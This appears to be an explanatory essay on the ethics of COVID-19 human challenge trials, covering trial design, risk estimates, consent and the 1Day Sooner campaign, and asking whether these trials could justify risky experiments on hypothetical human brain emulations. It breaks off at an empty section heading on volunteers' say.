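# Human challenge trials during COVID-19 as a precedent for risky research on brain emulations

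## What are human challenge trials and brain emulations?

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers under medical supervision to test a vaccine or drug or to observe the infection itself. Doctors have infected people on purpose to learn about disease for more than two centuries. In 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some scientists and philosophers proposed challenge trials with the new coronavirus, and in 2021 a British team infected a small group of young adults. Healthy people took on a risk for the benefit of strangers, and the scale of the emergency was a large part of the public case for letting them.

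A brain emulation is a hypothetical computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its workings and perhaps its experiences. Nobody has made one of a human being. If somebody did, researchers might want to run experiments that could hurt or destroy it. They might defend those experiments much as others defended the COVID-19 trials, by arguing that the subject bears a risk to protect others from a great danger, in this case from advanced artificial intelligence. Whether the COVID-19 trials support that defence depends on what made those trials acceptable.

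### How a challenge trial works

Influenza has one of the longest records of challenge trials. *The Future of Flu* (Sherman, Mehta and colleagues, 2019), a review of these trials, dates the modern series to 1937, when a team had 72 volunteers inhale a human influenza virus. About a fifth of them became mildly ill.

A trial run after the 2009 influenza pandemic is a good example of the routine. Matthew Memoli's group at the US National Institutes of Health wanted to find the dose of the pandemic virus that would cause mild to moderate illness in at least 60 percent of volunteers with few antibodies against it. The group made the virus in the laboratory, put it into the noses of 46 healthy people and kept them in isolation for at least nine days. Staff recorded symptoms and measured immune responses at fixed times. Volunteers could go home only after nasal washes on two consecutive days were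 free of virus. None had a significant complication.

Screening excludes people whose health would make the infection dangerous. The measured dose limits the illness to the level the study needs. Isolation protects people outside the unit. Close monitoring lets doctors intervene early with a rescue therapy, a treatment kept ready in case a volunteer's infection turns serious (for influenza, an antiviral drug).

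Researchers follow up with participants in challenge trials to catch harm that appears late. In the early 2000s, for example, a healthy 21-year-old in an influenza challenge trial had an abnormal heart tracing on the fourth day. It was normal again by day 15. On day 51 a scan found that his heart was pumping weakly, although he felt well, and it took about five months to recover. Sherman and colleagues stress that nobody established the trial virus as the cause; he had caught another respiratory infection on a trip in between. American researchers nonetheless ran no influenza challenge trials for nearly a decade.

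The usual alternative is a field trial, which waits for participants to catch the disease in ordinary life and then compares vaccinated with unvaccinated people. The difference in size is easiest to see with numbers. In 1942 and 1943 a team exposed 28 unvaccinated people to influenza, along with 44 who had received an experimental vaccine at least four months before. Ten of the 28 fell ill, and one of the 44. The standard measure of a vaccine's efficacy is the share of illness that it prevents:

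efficacy = 1 − (1/44) ÷ (10/28) ≈ 0.94

So 72 people were enough for a rough estimate of 94 percent. If one unvaccinated person in a hundred normally catches the disease over a season, a field trial would need about 1,000 unvaccinated participants to see the same ten cases, plus a vaccinated group for comparison, and it would have to run for the whole season. Field researchers also rarely know exactly when someone caught the virus, so they cannot follow the infection from its start.

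The small trial is faster, but its results may not apply to the old or the sick, who are most likely to die of influenza. The volunteers are healthy, and the illness is mild by design. Before 2020, researchers had also used challenge trials for malaria, typhoid and cholera, which can kill but have effective treatments.

### The ordinary conditions for research on healthy people

The rules are partly a response to earlier abuses by researchers. Doctors under the Nazi regime experimented on captives, and in the 1940s a US team in Guatemala deliberately infected prisoners and psychiatric patients with syphilis. Both involved deliberate infection, but nobody now treats them as respectable precedents for modern challenge trials.

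Unlike patients in an ordinary drug trial, challenge volunteers have no prospect of getting better because they took part, so, as Sherman and colleagues argue, only the benefit to society can justify the risk. Research ethicists call the good that a study can be expected to do for others its social value. Researchers must establish this first, and a badly designed study has none, however serious the disease. They also may not infect people if they could answer the question more safely, such as by using animals or cell cultures.

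The researchers must also reduce the risk as far as the study allows, which is the purpose of the screening, the dose and the rescue therapy. Volunteers must give informed consent, meaning that they understand what will happen to them and freely agree to it. Payment complicates consent because too large a sum might tempt people to ignore the danger, but too small a sum undervalues their time and discomfort. Sherman and colleagues do not settle on the right amount.

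Volunteers must also be free to withdraw at any point without penalty. A challenge trial volunteer can refuse further tests, but she cannot undo the infection and may have to stay in isolation until she can no longer pass it on. This limit on withdrawal is tolerable because the infection ends, usually within days. Finally, an ethics committee independent of the researchers reviews the whole plan before the study starts.

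Meeting one condition on this list does not make up for failing another. Researchers cannot justify a pointless study by getting volunteers' consent, or justify infecting someone who has refused by pointing to the study's value.

### What a brain emulation would be

The standard definition of a brain emulation comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. An emulation is a software model, built from a detailed scan of a particular brain's structure, that is so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

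They took the word "emulation" from computer science, where it contrasts with "simulation". A simulation reproduces a system's outward results. An emulation reproduces the internal causes of those results as well. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formal version. Let a system have a state x, which changes from moment to moment by a rule f that depends on its inputs I, and let it produce outputs O by a rule g:

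x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with state X and rule F, simulates the first if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state lead to the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f once each state of one system is matched to a state of the other. A model of a brain would probably fail the strict test, because tiny differences at the start can grow until the two systems diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser test, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation behaves as the original might have behaved.

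*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference between imitation and emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. A true emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

Sandberg and Bostrom call any such software a brain emulator. A "mind emulation" is a brain emulator accurate enough to have the experiences that go with a mind, and a "person emulation" is one that reproduces a particular mind. Person emulations matter most for research ethics. The person whose brain was scanned is the original, and the emulation is the copy.

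In their 2008 definition, Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that a team could emulate a brain without understanding it. The team would need only a complete list of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they affect one another. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that such a team might still have no idea how the parts give rise to consciousness. This matters for ethics because researchers could have a working person emulation and be unable to tell whether it felt anything.

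### How far the work has got

Emulating a brain requires recordings of a living brain's activity, a map of its structure, and a running model that combines the two, ideally in a body. Zanichelli and colleagues found that all three have improved greatly since 2008 but still have large gaps. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once at the level of single cells. The closest results cover about 80 percent of the brain in zebrafish larvae and about half of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*.

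Mapping a brain's individual connections destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software and human checkers then trace every nerve fibre through the stack of images. By 2025 complete maps existed only for small animals such as the worm and the fruit fly. The largest densely traced piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the whole. The largest human piece was about the same size, and people had fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

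In September 2026, Google researchers Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord in *A connectomics milestone*. With over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, it was the largest brain map to date by number of neurons. They wrote that modelling the 86 billion neurons of the human brain "remains out of reach".

A map of a brain's connections is still a long way from an emulation, as a widely publicised demonstration in March 2026 showed. The startup Eon Systems claimed to have connected an emulation of a whole fly brain to a virtual body, which walked, groomed and fed. *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, in The Decoder, reported that the company planned a mouse brain within two years but had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. The brain model came from a 2024 academic paper. *Можно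 ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explained which parts of that model were measured and which were assumed. The map supplied which neurons connect and how many contacts they share. Another model predicted the chemical type of each connection from the images. The firing threshold and the electrical timing were the same for every neuron, because nobody can measure them cell by cell.

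That model makes predictions that experiments can check. When its makers switch on the virtual neurons that detect sugar, activity spreads to the one that extends the fly's proboscis. The 2024 team tested such predictions on living flies, and some held while others failed. This is useful science, but it falls well short of a copied fly. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault reached the same conclusion when a wave of fly-brain stunts spread online that September. "We have not uploaded flies," he wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), after finding that most of the demonstrations whose code he could trace did not run the full loop from sensation to movement.

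A human emulation is "likely a few decades away", according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. Cost is one obstacle, though it is shrinking. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate of $200–300 million to image a mouse brain and a further $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that better software has since cut the cost of correction to about that of imaging. In November 2026, Stanford announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, which the team would train on five years of new data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about the twin's usefulness and feasibility. A model that learned only to predict brain recordings would be a simulation in the 2008 sense, not an emulation.

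Experiments on human emulations are therefore hypothetical. There is no subject to experiment on, and no laboratory is close to having one.

### Why anyone would want to experiment on emulations

Sandberg and Bostrom's first reason was that an emulation would be an ideal test bed for neuroscience. Zanichelli and colleagues add that clinicials could quickly try out treatments on one. Another reason concerns catastrophe. Some people fear that developers will build AI systems more capable than humans before anyone has solved the alignment problem, which is how to make such systems pursue human aims. A mind copied from a human brain would start with human motives and a human way of thinking, so it might be a safer route to advanced AI than a system built from scratch. Alternatively, many copies of a trusted researcher could work on the alignment problem itself. Either approach would require running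 early and probably faulty emulations, altering them and seeing what went wrong. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, rejects both hopes because of timing. Its author, who wrote it with help from an AI model, expects AI to match people in all areas within 20 years and probably within ten, well before human emulation. The author thinks a human emulation would then take at least another year or so, even with such AI to help.

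### How an argument from precedent works

People who argue from precedent start with a case that others already accept and conclude that a similar new case is acceptable too. The argument works only if the reasons that made the first case acceptable also hold in the new one, and no other difference counts against the new case.

Suppose an ethics committee has approved an influenza challenge trial because the illness is mild, a treatment is available, the volunteers consent, and the study will teach something useful. A team now proposes the same design for typhoid. Typhoid is a worse disease, but antibiotics cure it, so the committee's reasoning about risk still applies and the influenza trial is a fair precedent. Another team proposes it for rabies, which is almost always fatal once symptoms begin. That study could also be described as deliberately infecting consenting volunteers to test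 a valuable vaccine, but the influenza trial doesn't support it because the risk is no longer limited.

A difference between brain emulations and the COVID-19 trial volunteers matters if it affects the reasons that justified the trials. An emulation might be unable to refuse or leave, which matters because the volunteers' freedom to do both was one reason for accepting the trials. Running on a computer is not by itself a relevant difference, since the case for the trials didn't depend on what the volunteers were made of. The reasons that justified the trials may not be the ones people cited most often. If a trial was acceptable mainly because the risk was small and the volunteers were willing, a larger emergency does not make up for a larger risk or an unwilling subject.

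If the 2021 challenge trials fail as a precedent, experiments on emulations lose that support but are not proven wrong. Someone could still defend such an experiment on other grounds, for instance by arguing directly that the numbers at stake outweigh the harm.

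## Why did researchers propose infecting volunteers, and how did they defend the risk?

In March 2020 scientists expected a vaccine against the new coronavirus to take at least a year to 18 months. Much of that time would go on phase 3, the last stage of testing before a regulator licenses a vaccine. Phase 3 is normally a field trial with several thousand participants. Many of them would be trying not to catch the virus, which would slow the trial further.

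On 31 March, a bioethicist and two epidemiologists proposed replacing that stage with a challenge trial, followed by a separate study of the vaccine's safety (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020, *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*).

### The proposed trial

Each candidate vaccine would first go through the usual early trials, which look for obvious dangers, settle the vaccine dose and check for an immune response. Meanwhile, the team would give volunteers increasing amounts of virus to find a dose that infected most unvaccinated people, since a lower infection rate would mean the trial needed many more participants. The dose also had to cause an illness no worse than natural infection, which the team would check by comparing the volunteers with people of similar age who had caught the virus in ordinary life. Eyal and colleagues thought finding this dose might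 take several weeks and could begin before any vaccine was ready.

The main trial would need about 100 healthy volunteers aged 20 to 45 who had never had the virus. The team might randomly give half of them the vaccine and half a placebo. Once the vaccine had had time to take effect, the team would expose all of them to the virus. Staff would take throat swabs at least once a day and compare the two groups by how much virus they carried, how soon they had symptoms, or how many became infected. The volunteers would stay in isolation until they could no longer infect others.

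One danger was that a vaccine might make the disease worse, as some experimental vaccines against related coronaviruses had done in animals. Eyal and colleagues therefore wanted to expose small groups to the virus one after another and stop at the first strong sign of this effect. A field trial would reveal it only after many more people had received the vaccine.

A trial in a hundred healthy young adults cannot show that a vaccine is safe for the elderly. The last step would therefore be a placebo-controlled study in the community, with at least 3,000 vaccinated people and no deliberate infection. It would include older people and people with chronic illnesses. Researchers would watch participants for side effects for several months and measure their immune responses. If older people's immune responses were much like those of the protected young volunteers, regulators could infer that the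 vaccine would probably protect older people too.

Steuwer (2024), in *The Challenge for Coronavirus Vaccine Testing*, a later philosophical defence of challenge trials, notes that a study of that size would struggle to detect side effects that affect fewer than one person in 3,333. Estimates at the time put the rate of blood clots after some coronavirus vaccines at about one person in 100,000, so a group of 3,000 would most likely have had no cases. Field trials have the same weakness to a lesser degree, and Eyal and colleagues planned to keep following participants after applying for a licence.

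### The argument for running it

Eyal and colleagues' case has three main premises:

1. The trial has great social value, because a vaccine that arrives even a few months earlier could save many thousands of lives.
2. Competent adults can make it permissible for researchers to put them at risk, provided that they understand the risk and agree to it freely.
3. The net risk to each volunteer, meaning the risk of taking part minus the risk she would have run anyway, is low and might even be below zero.

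To support the first premise, they cited a model from Imperial College London that projected about 20 million deaths worldwide in 2020 even if countries shielded the elderly and slowed the spread of the virus. Whether a challenge trial would have saved time was disputed from the start.

They supported the second premise by pointing out that society asks volunteer firefighters to enter burning buildings, lets people give a kidney to a relative, and lets healthy people join early drug trials that can harm them and cannot help them. Eyal and colleagues left children out of the trial, although the disease was usually milder in children, because a child's consent would be less reliable.

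Eyal and colleagues relied on the three premises together and did not claim that the number of lives at stake could make up for a missing one. They wrote that challenge trials "do not violate participants' individual rights on the altar of emergency response". Steel, Buchak and Eyal (2020) were more explicit in a follow-up paper, *Why continuing uncertainties are no reason to postpone challenge trials*. They accepted that participants' interests deserve special protection and that there is an upper limit on the risk a study may impose, and argued that the trials could respect both. In their view, the emergency gives researchers a reason to run the trial, while consent and limited risk make it permissible.

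### How the proposal limited the risk

Eyal and colleagues relied on six things to keep the net risk low:

- The team would recruit only healthy people from age groups in which severe disease was rare.
- The vaccine might protect at least some of the people who received it.
- Many volunteers would probably have caught the virus anyway, so the trial would only bring their infection forward.
- The team would recruit people who were especially likely to catch the virus, such as residents of badly affected areas.
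- Doctors would monitor everyone closely and guarantee them the best available care, even if hospitals were short of beds.
- Regulators might have approved effective treatments by the time the trial began.

Careful selection, close monitoring and better treatment make the infection itself less dangerous. The vaccine can protect only the volunteers who receive it, not the placebo group. The chance that volunteers would catch the virus anyway lowers the net risk of taking part, because they would also face risk outside the trial, but it does not make the trial itself safer.

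A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let t be a volunteer's risk of dying if she takes part, b her chance of catching the virus if she stays at home, and d her risk of dying if she does catch it there:

net risk = t − (b × d)

Suppose a volunteer is certain to be infected in the trial and has a 60 percent chance of catching the virus if she doesn't join, and that infection carries a 0.03 percent risk of death in either case. Her net risk from joining is 0.03 − (0.6 × 0.03) = 0.012 percent. If the care in the trial halved her risk of dying there, her net risk would be 0.015 − 0.018 = −0.003 percent, so joining would make her slightly safer.

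### Would the volunteers have caught the virus anyway?

The chance b varied greatly from person to person. Someone who worked from home and saw few people might have had a good chance of avoiding infection until a vaccine came. For her, b was small and the net risk was almost the full risk of the trial. The same was true of anyone who would have become more careful as the news got worse.

The claim that a volunteer would have been infected anyway is also in tension with the trial's purpose, which is to speed up a vaccine. If she drops out, the trial will normally go ahead with somebody else and the vaccine will arrive just as early, so her alternative is to stay at home and wait for it. The more successful the trial is, the shorter that wait and the weaker the claim. Young adults might have been among the last to be vaccinated, which restores some of the claim's force but not all of it.

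Infecting volunteers earlier than they would otherwise have caught the virus also added risk, because doctors learned to treat COVID-19 better as 2020 went on. According to *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (2022), a history of the debate, improved care reduced the risk of death even before any reliable cure existed. A person who caught the virus in December was therefore likely to be safer than if they had caught it in April.

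Recruiting in badly affected areas would raise b, but Bull, Jamrozik and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies* that few places had both high infection rates and the specialist units a challenge trial needs. Infection rates also changed quickly as governments imposed and lifted restrictions, and a trial in a badly hit city could take staff and beds from other patients. Some people were more exposed to the virus because of poverty or discrimination, so choosing them for their exposure would add to an existing injustice. By November 2020 some of the trials' leading advocates accepted that researchers should not seek out people at higher risk.

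Bull and colleagues also showed that this calculation made little difference for young adults. A 60 percent chance of catching the virus anyway removes about 60 percent of the risk, but the risk was already a small fraction of 1 percent. If a disease killed one in ten infected volunteers, the same background chance would still leave a net risk of 4 percent. The low risk to young adults was therefore a stronger reason to think the COVID-19 trials tolerable than the claim that volunteers would have been infected anyway.

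In a second paper that spring, *Why Challenge Trials of SARS‐CoV‐2 Vaccines Could Be Ethical*, Eyal (2020) argued for a different comparison: whether a challenge trial was ethically better than a standard trial of the same vaccine. People in a field trial also take an untested vaccine, and those who fall ill may get worse care than they would in a research unit. This comparison is useful to an official choosing between the two designs. It is less useful to a volunteer who wants to know how much the challenge trial adds to her own risk, because people who catch the virus during a field trial do so in their ordinary lives.

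### Risk parity

The philosophers Richard Yetter Chappell and Peter Singer defended the trials by comparing their risks with those that society was already accepting. In *Pandemic ethics*, Chappell and Singer (2020) proposed a principle of risk parity. If it is permissible to expose some people, such as health workers, to a certain level of risk in order to reduce the overall harm from the virus, then it is also permissible to expose fully informed volunteers to a comparable risk in promising research on the virus. The principle compares risks as estimated beforehand, whatever happens later.

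Chappell and Singer compared challenge volunteers with hospital staff. In 2020 doctors and nurses treated infected patients at considerable risk to themselves, and most people thought this acceptable or even admirable. A volunteer might run a similar or smaller risk, and the result might help far more people. Chappell and Singer saw no rational basis for allowing one and forbidding the other, since a risk isn't worse merely because it arises in research. They added that volunteers would have chosen their risk, whereas an employer or the state had pressed many workers into theirs.

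Chappell and Singer also objected to the way critics counted victims. Paul Duprex, who directed a vaccine research centre in Pittsburgh, had warned on Irish radio against seriously harming a volunteer for the greater good. They asked why he did not worry equally about the people who would die if research went more slowly.

The principle applies only to fully informed volunteers, and Chappell and Singer reject "a crude utilitarian trade-off" that violates anyone's rights. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for medical research, the search for knowledge may never take precedence over participants' rights and interests. Chappell and Singer accept this but count a volunteer's wish to help others among her interests. That reading weakens the rule considerably, because if every risk that a generous person wants to take serves her interests, protecting those interests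 adds little to requiring her consent.

Risk parity also depends on society being right to accept the first risk. Many health workers lacked protective equipment in 2020. If it was wrong to send them to work without it, their exposure does not justify a similar risk elsewhere. Steuwer uses a better comparison, the volunteers who drive ambulances in rural areas. They could refuse, they knew they might spend a long time beside an infected patient, and health systems accepted their help.

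The expected benefit must also be comparable, so Chappell and Singer limit the principle to promising research. An ambulance driver can be fairly sure of helping the patient, whereas a volunteer may help test a vaccine that fails, as most candidates do.

Steuwer agrees that consent can justify risk in research as it does elsewhere, but he argues that researchers must do more than leave willing people alone. Other people may have no right to stop someone from climbing El Capitan without a rope, but they did not ask him to climb. Researchers create the risk and ask people to take it, so they need a good reason for asking. Steuwer therefore requires that the volunteer's sacrifice be neither pointless nor excessive, and he judges that a challenge trial with young, healthy adults would meet both conditions.

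### How large was the risk?

By the end of March 2020 researchers had estimates from the outbreaks in China. About 1 percent of infected young adults went to hospital, and at most about 0.03 percent died, which is roughly one in 3,300. If 100 volunteers became infected, the expected number of deaths would be:

100 × 0.0003 = 0.03

The chance that at least one of them would die would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03, or about 3 percent

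Researchers who ran 33 such trials should expect about one death among all the volunteers. Serious illness was much more likely. At a 1 percent risk of hospital treatment, 100 infections would lead to one admission on average, and the chance of at least one was about 63 percent. Anyone who approved the trial on these figures had to expect that a healthy volunteer might well be hospitalized.

The calculation could overstate or understate the risk. It assumes that all 100 volunteers become infected, although the vaccine might protect some and the dose might fail to infect others. The estimate for young adults also included people with chronic illnesses, whom the trial would exclude. But the 0.03 percent figure was for people in their twenties, while the proposal allowed volunteers up to 45, and the risk rises steeply with age.

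Estimates of the risk to young adults fell as more data came in. Steel and colleagues cited a French study from May 2020 that put the risk for people in their twenties at 0.007 percent, or about one in 14,000. In *Covid-19 vaccines*, a November debate in the medical journal BMJ, the campaigners O'Neill McPartlin, Morrison and colleagues put it at probably less than one in 20,000 for young, healthy volunteers. According to the historical review, the estimate for such a volunteer was one in 250,000 by the time a team at Imperial College submitted its plan for a challenge trial.

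| Estimate | Risk of death if infected | Expected deaths in 100 infections | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020, people in their twenties | 0.03% | 0.03 | about 3% |
| French study, May 2020, people in their twenties | 0.007% | 0.007 | about 0.7% |
| BMJ debate, November 2020, young and healthy | 0.005% or less | 0.005 or less | 0.5% or less |
| Imperial College plan, young and healthy | 0.0004% | 0.0004 | about 0.04% |

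The last estimate is 75 times lower than the first, partly because of better data and care and partly because of estimating the risk for healthy people alone. Those who defended the trials in the spring of 2020 did not yet have the lower figures, so they had to justify a risk of 0.03 percent.

They often compared that figure with the risk of donating a kidney, which kills about one donor in 3,000. Surgeons already accept this risk for donors, who gain nothing medically. The bioethicist Weijer (2020), in *Ethics must not be ignored when testing COVID-19 vaccines*, replied that surgeons know from decades of experience what happens to kidney donors, while doctors had known COVID-19 for only a few months. Weijer added that a well-matched kidney will very probably help its recipient, but only a minority of vaccine candidates are ever licensed. Weijer was right that the benefit to others was less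 certain, but a successful vaccine could help millions of people, while a kidney helps one.

Researchers could also lower each volunteer's risk by using less virus. Steuwer considers a dose that infects only half as many people and so at least halves the risk to each. The team would need about twice as many volunteers to get the same number of infections. With the early figures, 200 people would each run a 0.015 percent risk of death, and the expected number of deaths would still be 0.03. That number would fall only if a smaller dose also caused milder illness, which scientists suspected but had not confirmed. Steuwer still thinks the smaller dose is worthwhile because it spreads the risk more fairly.

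### Did the trials need a cure?

Weijer's main objection was that doctors had no reliable cure for COVID-19. He had helped write guidelines in 2016 that barred researchers from ever exposing volunteers to "irreversible, incurable or possibly fatal infections". Malaria and cholera were acceptable because drugs reliably cure them. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin agreed in The Hastings Center's *Human Challenge Studies for Covid-19 Vaccine* (2020), calling an accepted treatment a long-standing prerequisite. The World Health Organization had left this requirement off its list of criteria that May, and an AIDS vaccine organisation had protested.

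Supporters of the trials answered that researchers had never applied the rule consistently. Influenza units keep an antiviral drug at hand, but Bull and colleagues found no evidence that it can rescue a patient whose influenza has become severe. O'Neill McPartlin and colleagues said the same of influenza and of respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of chest infections, and researchers had infected volunteers with both for years. New York University ethicists Kyle Ferguson and Arthur Caplan gave dengue as another example in The Hastings Center's *Accepting the Challenge* (2020). A dengue challenge trial reported in 2016 had tested a promising vaccine, although the disease has no specific treatment.

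Weijer answered this in the BMJ debate. As he put the standard there, researchers may infect volunteers with a disease if they can cure it, or if they understand it well and it passes by itself without lasting harm. Influenza and RSV meet the second condition. He argued that COVID-19 did not, because it was perhaps ten times as lethal as influenza and could cause strokes and heart inflammation even in young people. Remdesivir, the drug researchers planned to keep ready, had just failed to reduce deaths in a large international trial.

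The dengue trial is not a full answer to Weijer either, because its researchers used a modified virus derived from an unusually mild outbreak, while he objected to infection with the ordinary coronavirus. But Ferguson and Caplan fairly pointed out that nobody could judge a challenge trial's risk without knowing which virus and dose the team would use.

So the two sides disagreed more about COVID-19 in healthy young adults than about cures. Steel and colleagues conceded that the disease was neither curable nor self-limiting, but said that a low enough risk was still acceptable. *Vaccines for COVID-19*, a scientific review from October 2020, suggested that in this group the infection might clear up by itself, as RSV and the common cold do.

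Bull and colleagues explained what different treatments can do. Some drugs stop an infected person from falling ill, others stop a mild illness from becoming severe, and a few save people who are already severely ill. Even those few rarely work every time. The steroid dexamethasone was a proven treatment for severe COVID-19, yet it prevented only about one death for every eight patients treated. Even malaria trials depend on early treatment, because a patient with severe malaria may die despite effective drugs. Treatment is therefore one of several ways to reduce risk. It might be unnecessary when the starting risk is very low and insufficient when that risk is high.

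That leaves little support for requiring a cure for its own sake. Ferguson and Caplan treat the requirement as a proxy for the duty to minimise risk, which seems correct. But Weijer's underlying concern still holds, because a cure also protects volunteers from dangers that researchers failed to predict.

### Harm that nobody could yet estimate

In 2020 nobody could know what COVID-19 would do to a person over several years. In *Back to WHAT?*, Solbakk, Bentzen and colleagues (2020) distinguished risk, strict uncertainty and ignorance, which people often confuse. Under risk, researchers know the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Under strict uncertainty, they know the outcomes but not the probabilities. Under ignorance, they do not know all the possible outcomes. Solbakk and colleagues argued that the debate had treated COVID-19 as a matter of risk when much of it was uncertainty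 or ignorance.

Solbakk and colleagues also invoked the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which a court drew up after trying Nazi doctors. It forbids experiments when there is prior reason to believe that death or disabling injury will occur, with a possible exception for researchers who experiment on themselves. Solbakk's group thought even this exception would not help, since the experts themselves knew too little.

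Steel and colleagues wrote their paper to answer this kind of worry. One objection was that volunteers could not give informed consent to unknown dangers. Steel and colleagues replied that researchers need only explain what they know and how much they do not know, since all research deals with gaps in knowledge. Another objection was that a few young, healthy people had died for reasons nobody understood, perhaps because of their genes. Steel and colleagues compared this with prescribing a useful drug that very rarely causes a severe reaction. They argued that a doctor who cannot tell which patients are vulnerable acts properly by treating each one as being at average risk.

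The risk was hardest to defend under pessimistic assumptions. Steel and colleagues imagined that the best estimate for the risk of death was 0.03 percent, but that the evidence allowed anything from 0.003 to 0.3 percent. A cautious person might assume the highest figure, which would mean 0.3 expected deaths among 100 infected volunteers and about a 26 percent chance of at least one death.

Steel and colleagues answered that this kind of caution suits people who decide for others. An ethics committee should probably assume the worst when it reviews research on children or on adults who cannot decide for themselves. Competent adults may choose how cautious to be, just as they choose which risks to run, provided that they decide in a reasonable way. Relying on the best guess is neutral, since the true figure might as easily be lower as higher, and the French estimate of 0.007 percent had just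 come in lower. Steel and colleagues added that a team could keep preparing and still cancel the trial if the estimates rose.

This is a good answer for the risk of death, although it leaves the trials a smaller margin than Steel and colleagues suggest. For the sake of argument, they accepted two proposed limits on research risk, 1 percent and the risk of donating a kidney. The early best guess of 0.03 percent was just below the one-in-3,000 risk of donating a kidney, and the pessimistic figure was about nine times higher. Whether the trials met the kidney standard therefore depended largely on letting volunteers use the best guess.

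The reply works less well for long-term harm, which Steel and colleagues hardly discuss. Nobody had a best guess for it, or a range around one, so a volunteer could not be neutral in their sense. According to the historical review, known mortality risk fell during 2020, while the known risk of lasting effects rose as doctors and patients learned more about long COVID, in which symptoms persist after the infection. A volunteer who had agreed in April based only on the death rate would have overestimated the risk of dying and missed the risk of lasting effects.

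Chappell and Singer thought that a volunteer could accept unknown risks as well as known ones, as long as the researchers were honest about them. People accept unknown risks in many choices, such as emigrating to an unfamiliar country, so a volunteer who does so need not be confused or irrational. But this does not show that the unknown risks are small, and researchers must still satisfy themselves that they are before asking anyone to accept them.

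### The duty not to harm

Macklin ended her essay by asking whether it is permissible to "intentionally inflict serious harm on a few for a possible benefit to many". She worried that researchers would deliberately infect volunteers, which they never do in a field trial. On this view, the duty not to harm would count against the trial even if a volunteer's risk were no greater than a nurse's.

One reader replied on the same website that Macklin had misdescribed the trial, since researchers would impose a low risk of serious harm on a few people who had agreed to it. Macklin later worded her objection more narrowly, as one to "intentionally inflicting risks of harm on healthy individuals". This wording is more accurate, because the researchers in Eyal and colleagues' plan would infect people intentionally but would choose the dose and the volunteers to avoid serious illness.

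The narrower objection also applies to many accepted studies. Ferguson and Caplan observed that researchers give healthy people experimental vaccines, which can cause severe reactions that no treatment reverses. They saw no good reason to consider a risk worse because it came from a virus instead of an injection. Unlike a deliberate infection, which is bad for the volunteer from the start, an experimental vaccine may benefit her. But volunteers in early drug trials often have no prospect of benefit either, and few people think those trials violate a duty not to harm.

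Chappell and Singer answered that delay also does harm. This argument may not persuade someone who thinks that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Steuwer agrees with Macklin that harms researchers actively cause deserve more weight, but he still defends the trials because people can waive some of their rights. A volunteer already gives up part of her right to bodily privacy when she lets doctors examine and inject her, and Steuwer argues that she can also waive her right not to be exposed to a moderate risk. If she does, the researcher who infects her does not wrong her.

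This reply relies on consent more than the other arguments do. A low net risk might make a trial reasonable for a volunteer, and social value might make it worth running, but her consent is what turns the infection from a wrong done to her into a risk she has accepted.

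## Who volunteered, and how good was their consent?

The defence of the trials relies heavily on consent, so it matters who came forward, what they understood and how easily they could have said no. Thousands of people volunteered in the spring of 2020, before any research team was ready to infect anyone.

### 1Day Sooner

In March 2020 Josh Morrison, founder of a group promoting kidney donation, and Sophie Rose, a Stanford biology graduate, set up a website where people could register interest in a challenge trial. It grew into 1Day Sooner, a non-profit that campaigns for challenge trials and for the people who want to join them. By October more than 38,000 people worldwide had signed up, including about 2,000 in Britain.

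On 15 July, 1Day Sooner published its *US Open Letter* (2020) to Francis Collins, the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The signatories asked the US government and its allies to prepare for challenge trials immediately, above all by producing the virus and securing units where volunteers could stay in isolation. They wrote that if the trials could safely speed up a vaccine, there was "a formidable presumption in favor of their use".

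According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical researchers sign open letter calling for COVID-19 human challenge trials*, 125 academics and more than 2,000 prospective volunteers signed the letter. The academics included 15 Nobel laureates, the vaccine scientists Stanley Plotkin and Adrian Hill, and many of the trials' earlier defenders, among them Eyal, Lipsitch, Smith, Chappell and Singer. T. M. Scanlon and Christine Korsgaard, philosophers known for denying that benefits to many people can simply outweigh a wrong to one, also signed, so the trials had support from people who don't decide such questions by counting the lives saved.

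Collins was not persuaded. In May he had said that challenge trials raised several ethical issues and did not seem the right path. He, the NIH's Anthony Fauci and two other scientists had also argued that results from healthy young people might not hold for the elderly. The virologist Angela Rasmussen thought that scientists knew too little about the disease to run the trials ethically. In November Macklin and four colleagues called them unethical "for now" and doubted that the trials would save much time with field trials already under way. In August the NIH had paid a laboratory to make the virus, but Fauci regarded a challenge trial as "Plan C or D", according to *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*.

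### Should volunteers have a say?

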